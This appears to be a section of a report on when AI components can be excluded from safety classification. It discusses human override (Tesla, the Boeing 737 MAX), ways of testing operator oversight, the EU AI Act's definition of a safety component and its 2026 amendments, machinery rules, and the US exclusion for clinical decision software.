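Crash counts can't show how often drivers fail to override. *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes involving driver assistance. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) adds three fatal crashes from partly redacted federal records. But nobody counts how often drivers correct the car in time, and a system that was engaged may not have caused the crash. In one fatal crash, investigators confirmed that the driver had overridden FSD (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver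 overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). Analysts therefore have to consider drivers who override when they shouldn't as well as drivers who fail to override.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a precedent from aviation that did not involve AI. It had a conventional program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow.

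Boeing's analysts rated an unintended activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic flight-control software, in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Aviation rules allow a major failure about 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour and a catastrophic one about 10⁻⁹ times, so the lower rating allowed a failure rate 10,000 times higher. The rating assumed that the pilots would recognise the movement, pull back on the control column, adjust the tail to relieve the force and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure that cuts power to the tail's motor. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing's own documents put a typical reaction time at about four seconds and described the outcome as catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten.

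Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case a single faulty sensor activated MCAS repeatedly, and the crew did not respond as the hazard rating had assumed. The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by activating MCAS alone, without simulating the sensor fault that would cause the activation. In the real flights, this fault also rattled the control column to warn of a stall and set off airspeed and altitude alerts.

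Indonesia's investigators also found that the assumptions, though consistent with industry guidelines, were incorrect. These assumptions had led Boeing and the US regulator to accept a system that relied on one sensor.

Pilots on both flights used their override. The captain of the Indonesian flight countered MCAS more than 20 times, but it kept pushing the nose down again. The Ethiopian crew cut power to the tail's motor but then couldn't move the tail by hand at high speed. Boeing's redesign depends less on pilots reacting quickly, because MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose gets too high, and can't push harder than the pilots can counter with the control column.

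### When override justifies an exclusion

However, Process Improvement Institute (2026) argues that a human response to an alarm or a troublesome reading can be a great safeguard, because people can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown. People do best when they have time and their own instruments. If the fuel tank has a separate float gauge, takes an hour to go from its normal limit to an overflow, and stops filling when anyone turns one handle, the operator is in a far better position to intervene than a driver at 70 mph.

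It also helps if the operator can act before she understands the problem. Adelard separates detecting a problem from explaining it and from stopping the harm. At the tank, the operator can close the valve because the level looks odd and find out later whether the AI or the gauge was wrong. The 737 MAX crews couldn't stop the aircraft while they worked out what was happening.

Some advice leaves even more time for checking. If an AI proposes a pipe layout, an engineer can calculate the stresses by a conventional method before anybody builds it. Adelard considers such uses potentially justifiable even when the AI fails often, because the check, if it works, stops a bad design from being built.

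The override supports an exclusion under these conditions:

- The owners need the person to reduce the risk by a factor of ten at most. Beyond that, the alarm, the controls and the person need a level of their own.
- The person can see the danger on instruments that the AI doesn't influence, and the conditions that mislead the AI don't also blind the person.
- The time available is longer than ordinary users need to notice the problem and act, including those who are busy with something else.
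- One simple action makes the machine safe, and the AI can't undo it.
- People go on checking after a long period without errors.

A weak steering motor meets most of these conditions when the driver's hands are on the wheel, but a hands-off motorway feature doesn't, regardless of who is legally responsible for the driving.

### Testing the assumption

Analysts can first estimate the risk as if nobody could override the AI. If that risk is tolerable, the component needs no level and the override is extra protection. If it isn't, the exclusion depends on the person, and somebody should measure how well that person overrides the AI when it is wrong.

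To measure human oversight, testers give ordinary users wrong outputs without warning during normal work and count how many they catch in time. Airports do something similar with software that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. The fuel tank's owners could make the AI display a false level while a separate device keeps the real level safe. The test has to include whatever else would happen in a real failure, such as other alarms, which Boeing's simulator tests left out.

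By the rule of three, the owners need about 30 such trials without a miss to show with 95% confidence that operators miss no more than one error in ten, and about 300 to show that they miss no more than one in 100. ISO 26262 requires less evidence for class C2. Under its annex, a test in which 20 out of 20 drivers avoid the harm can support that class, although the result shows only that about 86% of drivers can do so, slightly below the 90% that the class requires. For C1, the annex notes that a test may not be feasible because it would need so many people.

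Thirty false readings in a month would also train the operators to expect them, so the test would overstate how often they catch the mistakes of an AI that errs once a year. Spreading the readings over a year and a team of ten gives each operator only three in that year. The owners should repeat the test when they install a more accurate version of the AI, since operators who see fewer mistakes get less practice at catching them.

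## Who may declare an AI component not safety-related under EU law

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) has its own version of the exclusion, based on whether an AI system is *high-risk* rather than on integrity levels. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, document it, keep automatic logs, provide for human oversight, and show that it is accurate and robust. Providers of other systems are exempt from nearly all of these requirements.

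There are two ways for a system to be high-risk. One is Annex III, a list of uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The other concerns products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and toys. Under Article 6(1), an AI system in such a product is high-risk if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It is a *safety component* of the product, or is itself the product.
2. The product has to undergo a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks it against EU law.

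Neither condition mentions a person who can override the AI. Braband and Schäbe would normally exempt an assistance system because a human can override it, whereas the Act requires high-risk systems to have human oversight.

### The definition before and after July 2026

Article 3(14) of the 2024 Act defined a safety component as a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The Act did not define "safety function".

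The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the purpose test and added new paragraphs to Article 6:

| Provision | 2024 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(14), purpose test | "Safety function" undefined | A component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to persons or property |
| Article 3(14), failure test | Failure or malfunctioning endangers persons or property | Unchanged |
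| Article 6(1a) | None | Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control are not safety components |
| Article 6(1b) | None | Despite Article 6(1a), a system is a safety component if its failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety |

The amendment changes little where people could get hurt. A component sold to save energy may no longer count as having a safety function, even if it also happens to protect somebody. But if people depend on that protection, the component's failure endangers them and Article 6(1b) applies.

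The rules are less clear about damage to property. Suppose an AI saves energy in a refrigeration plant, and its failure could spoil a warehouse full of food but hurt nobody. The failure test in Article 3(14) covers property, but Article 6(1a) excludes systems that only optimise performance, and Article 6(1b) brings back only those that would endanger "health and safety". Read literally, these provisions exclude the refrigeration AI. One could argue that it is not "non-safety related", because Article 3(14) treats danger to property as a safety matter.

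The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, interpreted the old definition. Under the draft, a safety function is one the provider intends to prevent or mitigate risks, which excludes functions for optimisation or convenience. Parliament and Council largely made this interpretation binding law in the later amendment.

The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*. The new paragraphs of Article 6 apply from 2 August 2028. So do the requirements for high-risk systems in products, which were originally due a year earlier. For the uses in Annex III, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027.

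Existing products are exempt for longer. If a lift maker lawfully sells one unit of a door controller before August 2028, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

### Lift doors, lane assistance, crop spraying and toy music

The European Commission's help page for companies, *High-risk AI in regulated products*, applies the failure test to systems whose providers may not have had safety in mind.

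An AI that detects obstacles and decides when a lift's doors close is a safety component, because a door that closes on a passenger can injure them. This is true even if the provider only wants the lift to run efficiently.

The second example is lane assistance, which a provider may sell as a comfort feature. It is a safety component because it could steer unexpectedly and cause a collision. The Commission doesn't mention how often the car is in a situation where that would be dangerous or whether the driver could correct the steering. The automotive grade depends largely on those two estimates, so a function rated QM under ISO 26262 could still be a safety component under the Act. Its maker could argue that a steering motor too weak to overpower the driver endangers nobody, but the example doesn't settle that.

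In the third example, an AI selects which areas of a field to spray with chemicals. It may be meant to reduce chemical use, but it could endanger people nearby if it doesn't adequately account for them. ISO's machinery guidance treated a similar sprayer as harmless, but ISO considered the operator in the cab, whereas the Commission considers people near the field. If a driver used to watch for walkers and the AI now decides alone where to spray, ISO's comparison with an ordinary sprayer no longer shows that the AI is harmless.

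The Commission gives a toy's music recommender as an example of a system outside the definition. The recommender has no protective purpose, and a bad recommendation doesn't hurt a child. The example applies only if the recommender can't do anything more dangerous, such as raise headphone volume.

The draft guidelines also give the example of a gas appliance that uses AI to make combustion more efficient. The AI is a safety component if the appliance's design allows an AI failure to cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. A manufacturer can therefore keep the AI from being a safety component by fitting a separate device that cuts off the gas in time. This resembles the argument for separation in functional safety, except that the draft doesn't state how reliable the device must be or how often the AI may trigger it.

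### Safety functions that need no integrity level

The purpose test can include components that a hazard analysis would leave without a safety integrity level. The Commission counts detecting worn parts whose failure could hurt people as a preventive function. A learned crack detector needs no safety integrity level as long as the railway keeps its full inspections, but under the Commission's reading it still has a safety function because its provider intends it to prevent harm.

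The hydrogen forecasting system raises a similar conflict. Its designers claim usage level D, which is for AI outside the safety function, but the Commission lists detecting dangerous situations as a safety function. Both classifications may be correct, because the designers' claim is about whether the AI can disable the shutdown system, while the legal test is about the AI's purpose. Whether the system is also high-risk depends on the law that covers the equipment.

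### Does "failure" cover a model that works as built?

ISO 26262 doesn't count a performance insufficiency as malfunctioning behaviour. If the Act used "failure or malfunctioning" in the same sense, a provider could exclude a vision system that regularly fails to detect people, as long as its hardware and code were sound.

The European Commission reads the phrase much more broadly in its draft guidelines. It counts false negatives, false positives, drift, late outputs, and misclassification that leads to dangerous control decisions. The cause can also be outside the system, such as input data in an unforeseen format.

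Suppose the developers in the spraying example trained the network to tell crops from weeds and never considered people. When it sprays a strip where someone is standing, it has classified the plants correctly and done what its developers intended. The Commission nevertheless treats "not adequately accounting for the presence of nearby persons" as a reason to call the system a safety component. On that reading, a provider has to consider mistakes in the system's intended task and also things it was never designed to detect. ISO 21448 treats inadequate specifications in a similar way.

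The broad reading fits the amendment's aim of targeting AI that could harm people or property, since a machine can injure someone even when its network has no bug. A provider can respond that "malfunctioning" ordinarily means not working properly, and that the legislators kept the word in 2026 without defining it.

Only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question, because even the final guidelines will not be binding. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), the consultation on the draft ran until 23 June and there is no formal timetable for adoption.

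Under the draft, a failure also counts only if it is more than a "theoretical possibility" and endangers somebody or something in the product's actual context. Analysts who assume the worst output a component can physically produce would therefore sometimes find a hazard where the Commission doesn't. The Commission gives no probability threshold for telling theoretical failures from real ones, so providers have to judge this themselves.

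### The condition on third-party assessment

Under Article 6(1), an AI safety component is high-risk only if its product belongs to a group for which EU law requires third-party assessment. Manufacturers can assess many low-risk products themselves, and an AI system in one of these products isn't high-risk under that article even if it could injure someone.

An AI system can be high-risk even if no third party examined it before sale. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the independent body if it follows *harmonised standards*, European standards that give a presumption of compliance with the law. Under the Commission's draft, such products still meet the third-party condition because the law subjects them to extra scrutiny either way. The amending regulation confirms that manufacturers may still use this option for products containing high-risk AI.

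New Article 6(1c) also narrows this condition. A product that needs third-party assessment only because of other risks, such as radio interference that doesn't affect health or safety, no longer meets it. Without Article 6(1c), a connected device could have met the condition because of its radio.

### Machinery

Parliament and Council treated machinery separately. The amendment moved the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, which lists EU product laws. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Section B covers motor vehicles, civil aviation and rail, where, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains, the Act relies on each sector's own legislation to adopt the requirements.

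Article 6(1) of the AI Act still determines which AI in machinery is high-risk, but the requirements will come from the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add them through a *delegated act*, a legal act that Parliament and the Council empower it to adopt and can block. The delegated act must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious-incident reporting. It must apply by 2 August 2028. Until there are AI standards specific to machinery, manufacturers can show compliance by following those written for the AI Act.

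After the amendment, Article 2(2) of the Act lists Article 6(1) among the few provisions that apply to Section B products, but not the new paragraphs 1a to 1c. The new exclusions probably still apply to machines, because paragraph 1a defines the term that Article 6(1) uses, and the definition in Article 3(14) isn't on the list either. However, a lawyer could argue that they don't apply because Article 2(2) doesn't list them.

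The Machinery Regulation also requires third-party assessment for products listed in Part A of its Annex I, even if the manufacturer follows standards. As adopted in 2023, the list includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". It also includes machinery with such systems built in, though only the built-in system needs the assessment. The regulation defines a safety component more narrowly than the AI Act does, since the component must serve a safety function, endanger people if it fails, and be sold separately. The European Commission holds that only the AI Act's definition matters for classifying high-risk AI.

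A forklift with a learned emergency brake seems to belong on the list, because its AI has a safety function. A driverless truck may have a learned route planner that sends it through areas where people work. If nothing else protects those people, the planner meets the failure test. But the planner doesn't ensure a safety function, and driverless trucks are not otherwise on the list. The truck therefore needs no third-party assessment and its planner isn't high-risk, even though a planner failure could kill somebody. The same is probably true of the sprayer, because ordinary crop sprayers aren't on the list either. The maker must still make the whole machine safe under the Machinery Regulation, but the AI requirements don't apply.

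Even the forklift's classification is uncertain, because a network that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes may not have "self-evolving behaviour". If the phrase covers only systems that keep learning after sale, many learned safety functions built into machines would need no third-party assessment and would not be high-risk. A device that detects people and is sold separately is on the list in any case, but in Part B, where a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards can assess it without an outside body.

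### Who makes the decision, and who can overturn it

The provider, the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, decides whether a component is safety-related. It states the intended purpose in its instructions, technical documentation and sales materials, and the purpose test depends on that statement. The provider has less control over the failure test, because the consequences of a failure depend on how the product behaves. If a lift door controller fails, the door can injure a passenger even if the provider calls the controller an efficiency tool.

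According to the general part of the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider also can't avoid the high-risk class by excluding dangerous uses in its terms of service while its examples or marketing promote them. Limits on use must be clear, concrete and consistent across all materials. A system sold as suitable for almost anything, including a general-purpose AI system, counts as intended for high-risk uses too, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable.

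National market surveillance authorities supervise the provider's decision, but the Act gives them much more to work with for Annex III than for products. Article 6(3) lets the provider of a system in an Annex III area conclude that the system isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk, and the duties in the middle column below come with that option:

| | Systems in Annex III areas | Components of regulated products |
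|---|---|---|
| Written reasons for a negative finding | Required before sale | No such duty in the AI Act |
| Entry in the EU database | Required | Not required |
| Access for authorities | They can request the written assessment | They can request the product's technical documentation |
| Overturning the finding | Special procedure in Article 80, with fines for deliberate misclassification | General powers over unsafe or non-compliant products |

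Under the amendment, providers of Annex III systems no longer have to include a short summary of their grounds in the database entry, although they must still write the full assessment and hand it over on request.

Other laws do require product makers to document their work. The Machinery Regulation, for example, requires a risk assessment in the technical documentation, and an authority can act against a dangerous machine however its maker classified the AI. But a risk assessment can list a machine's hazards without explaining why the maker decided that a particular AI component wasn't a safety component. For products, Braband and Schäbe's condition that every exclusion needs an analysis is therefore stricter than the AI Act.

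An authority also has little reason to examine an unregistered component. It will probably learn of a wrong exclusion only after an accident or a complaint, or when an independent body examines the product for another reason. A provider that wants to avoid high-risk classification to save money, as it might with SIL 1, therefore faces less scrutiny for a lift component than for a recruitment tool.

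### When someone puts the component to another use

An exclusion depends on the setting in which the AI system is used. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes the system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's obligations.

Suppose a software company sells a speech recogniser for dictation, and a lift maker uses it to stop the doors when a passenger shouts "wait". If the door's other sensors can't prevent an injury, the recogniser becomes a safety component and the lift maker becomes its provider. The lift maker must then meet the high-risk requirements, including those on training data, even though it didn't train the model.

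The amended Article 25 requires the original company to supply adequate technical documentation, tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, and give it access for testing. The duty doesn't apply if the original company has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The software company can therefore avoid the duty with a sentence in its documentation, and the lift maker would then have to gather the evidence itself or buy a different recogniser.

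If the same recogniser goes into a crane, Article 25 doesn't apply directly, because cranes are machinery. Article 25 also isn't among the provisions that the Commission's delegated act has to reflect. Under the Machinery Regulation's own rule, anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties, but that rule doesn't oblige the recogniser's supplier to share what it knows.

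A change to the equipment around the AI is harder to handle when the AI's purpose stays the same. If the crane maker drops the stop button from a later model, the recogniser still detects "stop", but its exclusion no longer holds. The crane maker would have to notice this in the risk assessment for the new model. An operator who changes the equipment after sale, for example by removing a guard, may not think of the AI. Under the Act, the intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use", so a provider can reduce this risk by making the stop button a condition of use in its instructions. An operator who then removes the button is plainly using the recogniser outside its intended purpose.

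### Arguments over the narrowing

Parliament and Council explain in the recitals, the regulation's opening explanatory paragraphs, that their main reason was that the 2024 definition was too unclear for providers to tell whether they had a safety component. It therefore risked making more systems high-risk than the dangers justified. This is a version of the argument from proportion. An AI that only plans a cleaning robot's charging times would gain nothing from the full set of requirements. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents the change in similar terms and records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

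According to the recitals, the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation might overlap for machinery, and a consistent level of protection is crucial. Article 6(1b) also resolves much of the concern about the new definition, because a provider can't use the list of harmless purposes to exclude a system whose failure would injure people.

Trade unionists object mainly to the change for machinery. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026), writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The emergency brake doesn't engage, so the driver has to stop the truck. There is no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They argue that the Act already had ways to avoid duplicate paperwork, and that standards can't create a protection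 that the law doesn't guarantee. They also warn that any further narrowing of "safety component" could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking.

The forklift brake doesn't show a flaw in the new definition, because a brake meant to prevent collisions has a safety function under both the old and new wording. Workers also didn't lose requirements that were already in force, since those for AI in products had not yet started to apply. Ståhl and Romani make a stronger point about the uncertainty. Manufacturers of lifts can already read the requirements they will face in 2028, while manufacturers of forklifts have to wait for the delegated act. If the Commission is late, a forklift's AI could be high-risk without having to meet any high-risk requirements. The recitals cite the articles that allow companies to combine their paperwork under both laws, which supports the unionists' claim that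 a less drastic solution existed.

The amendment's supporters can reply that the delegated act must cover logs, which were the gap in the forklift case. Until the Commission publishes it, it is unknown whether the delegated act will cover logs as fully as the AI Act does.

### The US exclusion for clinical decision software

US law excludes some medical software on a different ground, that a professional can check it. Under a 2016 amendment to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software that gives health professionals recommendations is not a medical device if it meets certain conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, so a program that rates mammograms stays regulated. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't have to rely primarily on them.

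The Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on the exclusion in January 2026. The 2022 version had favoured software that offers several options over software that gives one specific answer. The agency now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The condition on independent review concerns whether the software enables professionals to carry out that review. The experiment with CORA and the sources cited with it suggest that doctors may not do it well.

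The EU has no equivalent to the US exclusion. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is itself a regulated product in the EU, and current medical device rules generally require third-party assessment for it, so it meets both conditions in Article 6(1). The same program could therefore be unregulated as a device in the United States and high-risk in the EU.
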